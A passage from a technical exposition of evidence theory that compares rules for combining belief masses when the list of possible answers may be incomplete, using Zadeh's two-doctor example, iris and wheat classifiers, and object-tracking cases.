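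The result changes abruptly when the conflict is total. With 0.01 left on tumour, the rule makes tumour certain. If each doctor is certain of a different diagnosis, κ = 1 and the rule puts all the mass on ∅, which means the patient certainly has an unlisted disease. Deng defends putting all the mass on ∅ with an example in which one source gives 0.2 to a and 0.8 to ∅, and the other gives 0.5 to b and 0.5 to ∅. The product of the two masses on ∅ is only 0.4, but no listed answer has the support of both sources, so the rule also assigns the remaining 0.6 to ∅. Deng finds this reasonable because sources with nothing in common suggest an incomplete frame. They could equally suggest an unreliable source, which is the other cause of conflict in Deng's account.

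Under Deng's rule, a source with no opinion can erase another source's evidence that the answer is unlisted. Suppose a scan puts 0.999 on ∅ and 0.001 on tumour, and a doctor who knows nothing puts all the mass on Θ. The doctor's m(∅) is 0, so the combined m(∅) is also 0, and tumour gets 1. The rule treats the doctor's ignorance as certainty that the disease is on the list, and this overrides the scan. No mass function can leave another source's m(∅) unchanged under this rule unless that m(∅) is 0 or 1.

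### Jiang and Zhan's modification

Because Deng's rule multiplies the masses that sources put on ∅, combining sources that agree the frame is incomplete also weakens the support for that conclusion. If ten sources each put 0.9 on ∅, the combined mass there is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. By contrast, Dempster's rule makes a listed answer more certain when ten sources agree on it.

Jiang and Zhan proposed a different rule in *A modified combination rule in generalized evidence theory* (2017). They objected that Deng's rule could leave the completeness of the frame in question even when the sources clearly indicated an answer outside it. As Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Sensing Attribute Weights*, explain, the modified rule counts ∅ meeting ∅ as support for ∅ and normalises it like any other set:

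m(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − κ′) for every non-empty A

m(∅) = m₁(∅) · m₂(∅) / (1 − κ′), where κ′ = κ − m₁(∅) · m₂(∅)

m(∅) = 1 if κ′ = 1 or if no listed answer keeps any mass. In Deng's example with a, b and c, κ′ is 0.94 − 0.42 = 0.52. Dividing by 1 − κ′ = 0.48 raises m(∅) from 0.42 to 0.875 and leaves 0.083 for a and 0.042 for b. Ten sources that each assign 0.9 to ∅ now give it nearly all the mass when combined.

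For the doctors, the two rules give almost opposite results. The first column shows how much mass each doctor moves from the leading diagnosis to ∅:

| Moved to ∅ | Tumour, Deng | ∅, Deng | Tumour, modified | ∅, modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

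With 0.1 on ∅, each doctor still gives the listed diseases 0.9 of the mass, but the modified rule assigns 99% of the combined mass to the disease being unlisted. The tumour problem recurs because the modified rule is Dempster's rule with ∅ as one more answer. The doctors now share two minority diagnoses, tumour and ∅, and whichever has the larger mass gets nearly all the combined mass. Raising each doctor's mass on ∅ from 0.001 to 0.1 reverses the conclusion, yet few physicians could judge that difference.

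With the modification, a source can express no opinion by putting half its mass on Θ and half on ∅, which leaves the other source's masses unchanged when the two are combined. Putting all its mass on Θ still removes the other source's mass on ∅.

As under Smets's rule, the mass on ∅ cannot support a disease identified later. Suppose the analyst treats the modified rule's 0.99 on ∅ as evidence that the frame is incomplete, adds abscess to the frame, and combines the result with the late scan, which gives 0.999 to abscess and 0.001 to tumour. The 0.99 then counts as conflicting with the scan, and tumour ends up with a mass of 1. He et al. criticise both rules for being unable to identify which class from outside the frame has appeared.

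### A pair of numbers for conflict

Deng also proposed measuring conflict separately, before combining the sources, with the pair κ and the Jousselme distance. Liu had earlier paired κ with a distance between betting probabilities. Deng objected that this distance is 0 between a source that assigns equal probability to three answers and one that represents total ignorance, although the two provide different information.

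Deng recommends relying mainly on the distance when the frame is complete. In one example with 20 answers, the first source assigns 0.6 to answer 7 and 0.4 to a set A, and the second assigns all its mass to {1, 2, 3}. As A grows from {1} to the whole frame, κ stays at 0.6. The distance falls from 0.79 to 0.60 when A is {1, 2, 3}, then rises to 0.84 when A is the whole frame. Deng takes this as evidence that the distance is the better measure. But mass on the whole frame contradicts nothing, so the high value there supports Martin's complaint that the distance counts ignorance as disagreement.

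Deng recommends κ as the measure of conflict when the frame is incomplete. In the example, the frame contains only b, and two sensors observe objects from different unlisted classes, a and c. Both sensors report 0.1 for b and 0.9 for ∅, so the distance between their reports is 0 although the objects differ. Deng gives κ as 0.81, but that is only the product of the two masses on ∅, and the definition gives 0.99. Either way, κ would be just as high if both sensors were observing the same unlisted object.

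Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence conflict measure based on OWA operator in open world*, point out that κ is 0.75 for two identical sources that each put half their mass on ∅. They prefer a single number that combines κ, the distance and a measure of correlation. The largest of the three gets two thirds of the weight and the second largest gets one third. For the identical sources, this number is still 0.5.

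Deng adds that no absolutely meaningful threshold exists for deciding when sources conflict. An analyst can treat the pair as a warning to look for a faulty source, but the combination rule does not use it, so the doctors' tumour diagnosis stands unless somebody acts on the warning.

### How a source arrives at its doubt

In Deng's examples the sources already have their masses on ∅, so later authors had to find ways to generate them. Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues start from measurements of known cases. For each class and each attribute, such as petal length, they calculate the mean and standard deviation and draw a bell curve with a height of 1 at the mean. To classify a new case, they read off how high the curves are at its measured value:

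1. If only one class's curve has a height above zero there, that class gets the height as its similarity.
2. If two curves overlap there, the class with the higher one gets its height, and the pair of classes gets the lower one.
3. If the similarities sum to less than 1, the shortfall goes to ∅. If they sum to more than 1, the method rescales them and ∅ gets nothing.
4. A weight for the attribute's reliability then reduces the similarities of the listed classes, and the mass removed goes to Θ.

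In their example, the frame is {a, b}, the similarities are 0.6 for a and 0.2 for {a, b}, and the weight is 0.8. The shortfall of 0.2 goes to ∅, a gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the remaining 0.32 goes to Θ. This fits Deng's two causes, because a poor match with every known class adds to ∅ and an unreliable attribute adds to Θ.

Ordinary cases also match imperfectly. A bell curve falls to 0.61 of its peak one standard deviation from the mean, so a case there puts 0.39 on ∅ if no other class overlaps. About a third of the members of a normally distributed class lie at least that far out. *A new approach for generation of generalized basic probability assignment* (2020) still called generating such masses quickly and effectively an open issue.

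*An Improved Classification Method Using a New Generalized Base Belief Function* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses triangles instead of bell curves. In one example, the four measurements of a Setosa iris, a species in the frame, put 0.50, 0.01, 0.54 and 0.34 on the empty set. Deng's rule multiplies these masses, which helps here because the combined m(∅) is only 0.001 and the flower gets the right label. The modified rule also labels it correctly, with 0.013 on ∅.

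Multiplying the sources' masses for ∅ works badly when the frame is in fact incomplete. In another example, a wheat grain belongs to a variety that is not in the frame. After a preliminary adjustment, ∅ has the largest mass in six of the grain's seven measurements, but Deng's rule gives ∅ only 0.003 and assigns the grain to a known variety. The modified rule gives ∅ 0.71.

Wei and colleagues' adjustment weakens each source by mixing it in equal parts with a mass function that is uniform over all subsets, including ∅, so that no source gives any subset zero mass. For the two doctors, mixing and then applying the modified rule gives about 0.40 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.09 to tumour and 0.01 to ∅. This result is believable, but it comes from weakening the sources, much as discounting does, and the empty set contributes almost nothing to it.

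### Hiding a class from the frame

Wei and colleagues also tested their method on classes hidden from the frame, which the experiments on averaging did not do. With Setosa hidden, their method recognised all 50 Setosa flowers as unknown and wrongly rejected one of the 40 flowers from the two known species. With one variety of wheat hidden, it recognised 59 of that variety's 70 grains as unknown and assigned the other 11 to the same known variety. It rejected none of the 60 grains from the known varieties.

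The Setosa test was easy. In the flower shown in detail, three of the four measurements match neither known species at all, so each puts a mass of 1 on ∅. Even without the adjustment, either rule would have put all the mass on ∅, because one such source makes κ equal to 1 under Deng's rule, and the modified rule leaves no mass on any listed answer.

Their test on a robot was much harder. The robot follows a wall using 24 ultrasound readings, and the task is to identify which of four actions it is taking. Wei and colleagues hid one or two of the actions and compared their method, which chooses between the rules according to the evidence, with each rule alone. The last column measures how well the results separate hidden from known actions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

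| Actions hidden | Method | Hidden cases found | Known cases rejected | Accuracy | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Deng's rule | 38% | 15% | 53% | 0.59 |
| One | Modified rule | 55% | 53% | 37% | 0.57 |
| One | Wei and colleagues | 34% | 14% | 52% | 0.59 |
| Two | Deng's rule | 49% | 12% | 64% | 0.68 |
| Two | Modified rule | 73% | 61% | 52% | 0.65 |
| Two | Wei and colleagues | 43% | 11% | 60% | 0.67 |

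The modified rule found more of the hidden cases mainly because it rejected more cases of every kind. No method did much better than chance with one action hidden, and the differences in separation were much smaller than the variation between configurations. Wei and colleagues' method was more accurate than the modified rule but not more accurate than Deng's original rule.

These results suggest that a source can detect an unlisted case if that case looks unlike everything on its list. Setosa flowers look different from the listed species, but the robot's readings during a hidden action probably resemble those during a known one. An unlisted disease that closely mimics meningitis would likewise give a doctor no reason to put mass on ∅, and a second doctor who saw the same symptoms would make the same mistake.

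A poor match can also come from a faulty instrument. A reading of 60°C from a broken thermometer fits no disease on any list, so a method based on similarity would put nearly all of its mass on ∅. If that mass is exactly 1, the combined result is ∅ under either rule, whatever the other sources report. Deng wanted mass on ∅ to indicate an incomplete frame, not an unreliable source, but the two can't be distinguished from a measurement that matches nothing, though a doctor can sometimes tell them apart by taking the temperature again.

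## Adding an explicit "none of these" to the frame

Instead of using the empty set for answers that nobody listed, an analyst can give them an element of their own. This element, N, stands for every answer that is not on the list, and the enlarged frame is:

Θ⁺ = Θ ∪ {N}

By definition, N ("none of these") excludes every listed answer, and the extended frame Θ⁺ includes every possible answer. A patient with an unlisted brain abscess, for example, falls under N. The closed-world assumption therefore holds again, and the analyst can use Dempster's rule with its normalisation.

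*Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* gives two options for a frame known to be incomplete: Smets's rule, or a "hedging closure procedure" followed by a return to the ordinary theory. It credits the procedure to Yager's 1983 paper *Hedging in the combination of evidence* and calls the element added to the frame a closure element. It recommends always including one if the frame may change over time, since new information could otherwise rule out every answer. Martin and Osswald also mention that adding an element can open a closed world.

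A probability distribution can include "none of these" (N), so *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) goes too far in arguing that probability theory assumes an exhaustive list and therefore cannot express doubt about unlisted possibilities. But the distribution has to give N an exact probability, whereas a mass function can give it a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

### Where the doctors put their doubt

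Adding N to the frame changes nothing if the doctors' masses stay the same. Neither doctor assigns mass to a set containing N, so N has a plausibility of 0 and Dempster's rule still makes tumour certain. For N to have an effect, the doctors have to assign mass to sets containing it, based on how much they doubt that the list is complete.

Suppose each doctor moves 0.1 from the leading diagnosis to N. The first now gives 0.89 to meningitis, 0.01 to tumour and 0.1 to N, and the second does the same with concussion in place of meningitis. They overlap only on tumour and N, where the products are 0.0001 and 0.01. Dividing by the total of 0.0101 gives N a mass of 0.99. This is Zadeh's problem again, with N in place of tumour, since each doctor gave the listed diseases nine times as much support as N.

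The doctors could instead move the 0.1 to Θ⁺, which means that their evidence may be worthless and the disease could be anything, listed or not. The last column of the table shows what happens when a scan then gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to Θ⁺:

| Moved from each leading diagnosis | Meningitis and concussion, each | Tumour | N | Θ⁺ | Meningitis after the scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
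| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to N | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to Θ⁺ | 0.468 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 to N and 0.1 to Θ⁺ | 0.395 | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.88 |

Most of the benefit here comes from the mass on Θ⁺, which keeps each doctor from ruling out the other's diagnosis. Even when both doctors also support N directly, N gets only 0.15. The third row is close to ordinary discounting at a reliability of 0.9, except that an unlisted abscess now has a plausibility of 0.053, whereas discounting to the original frame gave it 0.

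The second row matches the result of Jiang and Zhan's modified rule, which in effect treats ∅ as one more answer. But here a doctor who knows nothing can put all the mass on Θ⁺, which includes N, and leave the other doctor's support for N intact. Under the modified rule, a doctor who put all the mass on Θ erased that support.

Mass on N can also be transferred to a disease identified later. When the analyst adds abscess to the frame, N splits into "abscess" and "anything still unlisted", and mass on N becomes mass on that pair. If the late scan gives 0.999 to abscess and 0.001 to tumour, combining it with any of the last three rows gives abscess a belief of about 0.999 or more. Under Smets's rule, the mass on ∅ could never be transferred to abscess.

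However, one doctor can still rule out N by leaving it out of every focal set, whatever the other doctor reports. The analyst therefore has to ask every source about the enlarged frame, including those who reported before N was added.

### A zebra and an elephant

In 2016 Daniel analysed what the empty-set mass means when the frame may be incomplete, and recommended an explicit extra element. His main reason was that N separates support for something new from conflict. If each doctor moves 0.1 to N, the conjunctive masses before normalising are:

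- 0.01 on N, where both doctors support an unlisted disease
- 0.0001 on tumour
- 0.9899 on ∅, of which 0.8099 comes from clashes between listed diagnoses and 0.18 from one doctor's N meeting the other's diagnosis

If the doubt were on ∅ instead of N, Smets's rule would put 0.9999 on ∅ and merge the first and last of these. After adding N, an analyst can remove the 0.9899 by normalising or keep it on ∅ as a measure of conflict. Daniel also considered adding ∅ to the frame as an element, but that leaves two empty-set masses and no clear way to interpret them.

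The rule also treats N and the listed answers alike, so N gains no unfair advantage. In the fair-die case, where m(∅) had overwhelmed the six faces, N starts with less mass than any face and still has less after combination.

Daniel shows where the mass should go with the example of an observer who knows only European animals and travels to Africa. When the observer sees a zebra, the evidence supports {horse, N}, because the animal looks like a horse but could be something similar that is not on the list. An elephant or a crocodile looks like nothing on the list, so some of the mass should go to N itself. The amount depends on how clearly the observer saw the animal.

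The same distinction would help with the doctors. If the frame includes N, a doctor who recognises a textbook case of meningitis can put 0.99 on {meningitis}, while one who chose meningitis as the best of three poor matches can put 0.99 on {meningitis, N}.

### Matching objects from one moment to the next

Object tracking has used an element like N since at least 2000, when Royère, Gruyer and Cherfaoui introduced the "extended open world" in *Data association with believe theory*. The framework was meant to show how much the experts conflict and whether the frame needs a new hypothesis.

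Clerentin, Delahoche and colleagues, in *An Uncertainty Propagation Architecture for the Localization Problem*, used an explicit "none of these" for a robot that finds its position by tracking landmarks such as corners and edges. The robot predicts the angle at which each landmark should next appear and compares this with the angles it observes. For each prediction, the frame contains all the current observations and a wildcard, written *, which means none of them is the predicted landmark. If * gets the most mass, the robot has lost track of the landmark, at least temporarily. An observation that matches no prediction can start a new track.

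Mercier, Lefevre and Jolly (2009), in *Object association in the TBM framework, application to vehicle driving aid*, use a similar element, "no object", for tracking obstacles around a vehicle. In their worked example, a system detects an object and has to decide whether it is A or B, two objects detected a moment earlier, or neither. The evidence about A gives 0.20 for a match and 0.45 against, and the evidence about B gives 0.45 for and 0.15 against. The rest is undecided. Evidence against A supports {B, N}, because the object could be B or a new one:

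| | {B}: 0.45 | {A, N}: 0.15 | Θ⁺: 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **{A}: 0.20** | ∅: 0.0900 | {A}: 0.0300 | {A}: 0.0800 |
| **{B, N}: 0.45** | {B}: 0.2025 | {N}: 0.0675 | {B, N}: 0.1800 |
| **Θ⁺: 0.35** | {B}: 0.1575 | {A, N}: 0.0525 | Θ⁺: 0.1400 |

Neither piece of evidence gave any mass to N alone, but N gets 0.0675 because one piece counts against A and the other counts against B. The empty set, ∅, gets 0.09 because the evidence matches the object with both A and B. On a frame without N, both amounts would go to ∅, for a total of 0.1575, and nobody could tell a new object from a contradiction. The betting probabilities are 0.55 for B, 0.25 for N and 0.20 for A, so the system identifies the object as B.

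N works well here because the system can calculate its mass from the sensors' measurements of how badly each pair matches. Zadeh's doctors reported only the diagnoses they favoured, which gives no similar basis for calculating the mass on N.

### When N belongs to every focal set

An analyst who doubts the list but has no idea how much could add N to every focal set. The first doctor's masses become 0.99 on {meningitis, N} and 0.01 on {tumour, N}, and the second's become 0.99 on {concussion, N} and 0.01 on {tumour, N}. All four pairs of sets now overlap:

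| First doctor | Second doctor | Intersection | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {meningitis, N} | {concussion, N} | {N} | 0.9801 |
| {meningitis, N} | {tumour, N} | {N} | 0.0099 |
| {tumour, N} | {concussion, N} | {N} | 0.0099 |
| {tumour, N} | {tumour, N} | {tumour, N} | 0.0001 |

N gets 0.9999, exactly the mass that Smets's rule leaves on ∅. Daniel observed that the two approaches always coincide under this condition. The proof is short:

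1. Write each focal set on the enlarged frame as A ∪ {N}, where A is the corresponding set of listed answers.
2. For any two of them, (A ∪ {N}) ∩ (B ∪ {N}) = (A ∩ B) ∪ {N}. Each product therefore goes to the set that Smets's rule would give it, with N added.
3. Adding up the products gives m⁺(C ∪ {N}) = m∩(C) for every set C of listed answers. When C is empty, this becomes m⁺({N}) = m∩(∅) = κ.
4. Every intersection contains N, so none is empty. There is no conflict on the enlarged frame, and Dempster's normalisation divides by 1.

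The result still has N in every focal set, so the same steps apply to a third source and any after it.

The drawback is that no set of listed answers can have any belief. Every focal set contains N, so none is a subset of {tumour}, or even of {meningitis, concussion, tumour}, and no mass counts towards belief in either. Even a perfectly reliable pathologist with conclusive evidence of a tumour could only put all the mass on {tumour, N}, which would leave the belief in a tumour at 0.

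If m(∅) is read simply as support for an unlisted answer, and the suspects in a murder are Peter, Paul and Mary, then every contradiction between witnesses supports the guilt of an unknown fourth person, and the belief that one of the three did it is always 0. Smets's other reading, in which m(∅) measures contradiction, avoids this problem because it does not treat the empty set as an answer.

The equivalence also ends when someone has to make a decision. Sharing each set's mass equally among its members gives N a betting probability of 0.99995 and tumour 0.00005. Smets's pignistic transformation discards the 0.9999 and gives tumour a probability of 1, so a physician who took the 0.9999 as support for an unlisted disease would be inconsistent to use it.

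In some cases N does belong in every set. Suppose three independent tests each count against one of the three listed diseases to degree 0.9, and none bears on unlisted ones. The first test supports {concussion, tumour, N}, and the others support similar sets. Together they give N a belief of 0.9³ = 0.729. On the original frame the same 0.729 would be conflict, and Dempster's rule would delete it. The open-world reading of m(∅) is right here because the tests only count against listed diseases, whereas each doctor's evidence positively supported one.

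### Sources with different lists

An answer missing from one source's list may be on another's. Janez and Appriou's 1996 paper, *Théorie de l'Evidence et cadres de discernement non exhaustifs*, deals with this case. Its main application is a classifier with no training examples for some kinds of object. The common frame contains every answer that at least one source lists, but not N ("none of these"), so it still omits any answer that all the sources missed.

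Such a classifier can mistake an unlisted object for a listed one. In one of their simulations, a source whose list contained only objects 1, 2 and 3 labelled object 4 as object 3 in 68% of cases and as object 2 in 30%. Support for a listed answer may therefore be evidence for an unlisted one that resembles it.

They compare three methods for combining such sources:

- **Minimum commitment**, which they take from Smets, adds all of a source's missing answers to each of its focal sets.
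- **Association by compatibility** adds a missing answer only to focal sets containing a listed answer that closely resembles it. Every missing answer must be linked to at least one listed answer.
- **Plausibility correction** leaves the sources' frames as they are and combines only the plausibilities of single answers.

Plausibility correction requires the two lists to overlap. With Θc for the answers they share, the steps are:

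1. Choose one source as the reference, and keep its plausibility Pl₁ for answers that only it lists.
2. For a shared answer, multiply Pl₁ by the other source's plausibility conditioned on Θc, which is Pl₂ / Pl₂(Θc).
3. For an answer that only the other source lists, multiply Pl₂ by Pl₁(Θc) / Pl₂(Θc). This puts both sources on the same scale, using the shared answers as the link.
4. Choose the answer with the highest result. Only the ratios matter, and some results can exceed 1.

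In Zadeh's example, suppose the first doctor had considered only meningitis and tumour, and the second only concussion and tumour. Minimum commitment turns the first doctor's masses into 0.99 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.01 on {tumour, concussion}, and the second's into 0.99 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.01 on {tumour, meningitis}. The masses then do not conflict, and Dempster's rule puts 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 on meningitis alone, 0.0099 on concussion alone and 0.0001 on tumour.

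For the compatibility method, suppose that meningitis and concussion resemble each other more than either resembles a tumour. The plausibilities are:

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum commitment | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Association by compatibility | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Plausibility correction | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

All three give a believable result, but they are appropriate only if neither doctor considered the other's diagnosis. If the first doctor considered concussion and excluded it after an examination, adding it back discards that evidence. A mass of zero looks the same whether a doctor excluded a diagnosis or never considered it, so the analyst needs to know which diagnoses each doctor considered.

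Janez and Appriou tested the three methods on two sources that each covered three of four objects, with 100,000 random observations per object in each simulation. When each source could easily distinguish the object that only it covered from the two that both covered, all three methods came close to the accuracy of two complete sources combined by Bayes's rule. In harder conditions, association by compatibility did clearly better than the others, even in a simulation designed to favour plausibility correction, but it also used extra information about which objects resemble each other. The data were artificial, with a single normally distributed measurement per source, and Janez and Appriou recommended testing the methods on real data with more objects.

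### How much for N, and how many elements?

None of these proposals gives a general rule for how much mass to put on N, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. If the doctors put nothing on Θ⁺, increasing each doctor's mass on N from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the combined mass on N from 0.01 to 0.99. If each doctor also leaves 0.1 on Θ⁺, the same increase raises the combined mass on N only from about 0.001 to 0.15. It therefore seems safer to put general doubt about the list on Θ⁺ and reserve N for specific evidence that the listed answers fit badly.

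A hospital's records might show how often the final diagnosis was missing from the initial list. But if both doctors took their mass on N from the same records, Dempster's rule would count that evidence twice. The records should enter the combination once, as a separate source.

A single N can also hide disagreement. Suppose two observers watch the same animal. One thinks it looks like an unknown mammal and the other thinks it looks like an unknown reptile, so each gives 0.9 to N and 0.1 to Θ⁺. Dempster's rule then gives 0.99 to N, as if they agreed. Daniel suggests using several elements where the application needs them, such as "new mammal", "new bird" and "new reptile". The observers' evidence then conflicts, with κ = 0.81, and Dempster's rule gives 0.47 to each of their two answers.

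Skau, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets*, make the related criticism that the wildcard cannot distinguish one missing answer from several unless someone adjusts the masses. In the tracking system of Mercier and colleagues, for example, each known object can match at most one detected object, but "no object" can match any number of them, so two different new vehicles get the same label.

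If N is split into several elements, each extra element doubles the number of subsets. Splitting also changes the betting probabilities. If the doctors know nothing and all the mass is on Θ⁺, equal sharing gives a single N a betting probability of 1/4. Splitting N into three kinds of unlisted disease raises their total to 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about the patient.

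## Recording what is ruled out: complements and negation

Two companies have each trained a classifier to identify irises, the first using only setosa and versicolor flowers and the second using only versicolor and virginica. They do not share data, so anyone who wants to identify a flower among all three species has to combine the two outputs. *Combination of Sources of Evidence with Distinct Frames of Discernment*, by He and colleagues, opens with this example and describes such mismatched lists of classes as a common problem in building recognition systems.

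Suppose the flower is a setosa. The first classifier gives 0.9 to setosa and 0.1 to versicolor. The second covers only versicolor and virginica, both wrong here, and gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Dempster's rule then makes versicolor certain. It does the same for every flower, because versicolor is the only species both classifiers cover.

The second classifier gives setosa no mass only because it has no such category, but the zero looks the same as a deliberate exclusion. One remedy is to record what each source has ruled out and leave everything else open.

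### Sets with a flag

In the complementary theory that Skau and colleagues proposed in 2023, every focal set u has a True or False flag. The pair (u, True) supports the claim that the answer is in u. The pair (u, False) supports "anything but u", including answers that nobody has listed yet. If the analyst later adds such an answer to the frame, only (u, False) covers it.

The flag gives two versions of the empty set and two of the whole frame:

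| Focal set | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| (∅, True) | no answer can be right, whatever anyone adds to the list |
| (Θ, False) | none of the listed answers is right |
| (Θ, True) | one of the listed answers is right |
| (∅, False) | the answer could be anything |

The last two rows remove an ambiguity in Yager's rule, where mass on Θ could mean either "one of these three diseases" or "we don't know".

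To combine two sources, the analyst multiplies masses as usual and gives each product to an intersection. There are four cases:

| First source supports | Second source supports | Product goes to | Flag of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | v | the answers that u and v share | True |
| u | anything but v | u without the members of v | True |
| anything but u | v | v without the members of u | True |
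| anything but u | anything but v | anything outside u ∪ v | False |

By the last row, "not meningitis" and "not concussion" combine to "neither meningitis nor concussion". The sources do not need a common frame. The combination is associative because it uses ordinary intersections within some larger list, which nobody has to write down.

For a single fixed list, the theory is equivalent to adding the catch-all element N. The pair (u, True) corresponds to u, and (u, False) corresponds to N together with every listed answer outside u. The flags therefore add no new kind of statement, but they save work when sources have different lists or a list grows, because the analyst would otherwise have to work out which answers each source's N covers.

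### Splitting a conflict of 0.07

Skau and colleagues illustrate the rules with two sources. The first knows only answers A and B, and the second knows only B and C. In words, their masses and the sixteen products are:

| | Not B: 0.4 | C: 0.3 | B or C: 0.2 | Neither B nor C: 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anything: 0.3** | Not B: 0.12 | C: 0.09 | B or C: 0.06 | Neither B nor C: 0.03 |
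| **Not A: 0.4** | Neither A nor B: 0.16 | C: 0.12 | B or C: 0.08 | None of the three: 0.04 |
| **Not B: 0.2** | Not B: 0.08 | C: 0.06 | C: 0.04 | Neither B nor C: 0.02 |
| **A or B: 0.1** | A: 0.04 | Contradiction: 0.03 | B: 0.02 | A: 0.01 |

On the ordinary frame {A, B, C}, the empty set would get 0.07. With flags, this splits into 0.03 and 0.04. The 0.03 comes from one source supporting "A or B" while the other supports C, and no new answer could reconcile them. The 0.04 comes from one source excluding A while the other excludes B and C. Both can be right if the answer is a fourth one, D.

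If the analyst adds D, the 0.04 becomes belief in D and the 0.03 stays where it is. The plausibility of D is 0.45, the total mass on all the denials, because none of them rules out D.

The flags separate contradictions between positive claims from gaps left by denials, but they do not show whether the claims or denials were sound. When two people who agree that a die is fair combine their beliefs, 5/6 of the mass still falls on (∅, True). Mass on (Θ, False) can come from a source that wrongly ruled something out.

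### Irises and a satellite image

In their first experiment on real data, Skau and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the three iris species. Each was a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of a class from examples of that class alone. They trained each classifier on 30 flowers of its species and tested the classifiers on 20 other flowers from each species. A classifier put all its mass on ({species}, True) if it accepted a flower and on ({species}, False) if it rejected the flower.

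Combining only the versicolor and virginica classifiers gave these results:

| Flower | Right species | Wrong species | Neither accepted it | Both accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setosa, not on the list | – | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Versicolor | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Virginica | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 23 flowers that neither classifier accepted were assigned to "neither versicolor nor virginica", and 20 of them did belong to an unlisted species. Adding the setosa classifier moved all 20 to setosa, and the earlier masses did not need to be recalculated. The other three flowers were then assigned to "none of the three species", although each belonged to one of them. When the list of species is complete, the mass on "none of the three species" measures how often the classifiers reject flowers of their own species.

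Setosa is also easy to recognise as different, as it was in the test by Wei and colleagues. Skau and colleagues count every rejection as firm evidence against the species, which they justify by the similarity of the training and test flowers. They add that if the test flowers might come from another population, a rejection could count as no information, with the mass on (∅, False).

Their second experiment used an image of Anchorage, Alaska, that a Sentinel-2 satellite took in August 2021. Specialists in remote sensing identify materials by comparing how strongly a pixel reflects two bands of light:

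ND = (X₁ − X₂) / (X₁ + X₂)

Each index has a lower and an upper threshold. For vegetation these are 0.2 and 0.5, so a pixel with an index of 0.35 is halfway and gets a mass of 0.5 on "vegetation" and 0.5 on "not vegetation". The water index works the same way. The third index responds to both snow and water, so it supports {water, snow} or its complement.

For a snowy pixel, the first two indices give "not water" and "not vegetation", and the third gives "water or snow". Combining the three leaves only snow, though no single index identifies it.

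When the list held only water and vegetation, a large part of the image fell under "neither". Adding snow left far fewer pixels unclassified, and most of those showed urban areas or open rock. The masses on water and vegetation hardly changed, and there was little contradiction anywhere. Skau and colleagues judged this by comparing the results with the colour image and give no accuracy figure. The snow index can also respond to clouds, so it would be useful to measure accuracy against known ground cover.

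### The doctors as a pair of denials

The flags do not change the result for the two doctors' original reports. Each doctor supported particular diseases, so every focal set has the flag True. The contradiction gets a mass of 0.9999, and normalising still makes tumour certain.

In slides for a 2023 conference, Skau and colleagues therefore ask each doctor instead how strongly the evidence counts against each disease. With the diagnoses assigned as in this case, the first doctor says it is definitely not concussion and probably not a tumour. That puts 0.99 on ({concussion, tumour}, False) and 0.01 on ({concussion}, False). The second doctor does the same with meningitis in place of concussion.

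Two denials combine by union, so three of the four products, totalling 0.9999, go to "none of the three diseases". The remaining 0.0001 goes to "neither meningitis nor concussion". No mass goes to (∅, True). Skau and colleagues conclude that the patient most likely has a disease that nobody considered.

Skau and colleagues do the same with weather forecasts in their 2025 guide. Alice rules out hail and gives 0.9 to ruling out snow as well. Bob rules out rain and, by his masses, also gives 0.9 to ruling out snow. Combining their evidence gives 0.99 to "neither rain, snow nor hail" and 0.01 to "neither rain nor hail". Snow has a plausibility of 0.01, while sleet, which was not on the list, has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

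This gives the right answer when both forecasters have good evidence against the listed answers and none for any of them. The guide presents it as a solution to Zadeh's problem, but there the first doctor thought that the patient had meningitis. Recording only "not concussion, probably not a tumour" discards the first doctor's support for meningitis, and the second doctor's denial then makes meningitis impossible. The numbers are the same as when N belongs to every focal set. If the second doctor is wrong, the hospital will search for an unlisted disease while the patient has meningitis.

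Betting probabilities again depend on the list. "Anything but snow" has no fixed number of members, so the guide chooses a list before dividing the mass on "anything but snow" equally among its members. With a mass of 0.4 on rain and 0.6 on "anything but snow", rain has a betting probability of 0.7 if the list is rain, snow and hail, but 0.6 if sleet is added.

### The full negation transformation

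He and colleagues also turn support into denial, but each source denies only the answers that it has shown some sign of considering. Their full negation transformation has five steps:

1. Check the open-world criterion, which holds if some focal set of one source overlaps no focal set of the other. If it does not hold, use Dempster's rule on the original masses.
2. List each source's live answers, meaning those that belong to at least one of its focal sets.
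3. Pool both sources' live answers into an extended frame, Ω.
4. Read support for A as denial of the source's other live answers. The mass on A moves to Ω without those answers.
5. Combine the new masses by Dempster's rule.

For the setosa flower, the first classifier's possible answers are setosa and versicolor. Its 0.9 for setosa becomes 0.9 for "not versicolor", or {setosa, virginica}. The second classifier's 0.8 for versicolor becomes 0.8 for "not virginica", or {setosa, versicolor}. The only species in both sets is setosa, which gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Another 0.18 goes to {setosa, virginica}, 0.08 to versicolor and 0.02 to virginica.

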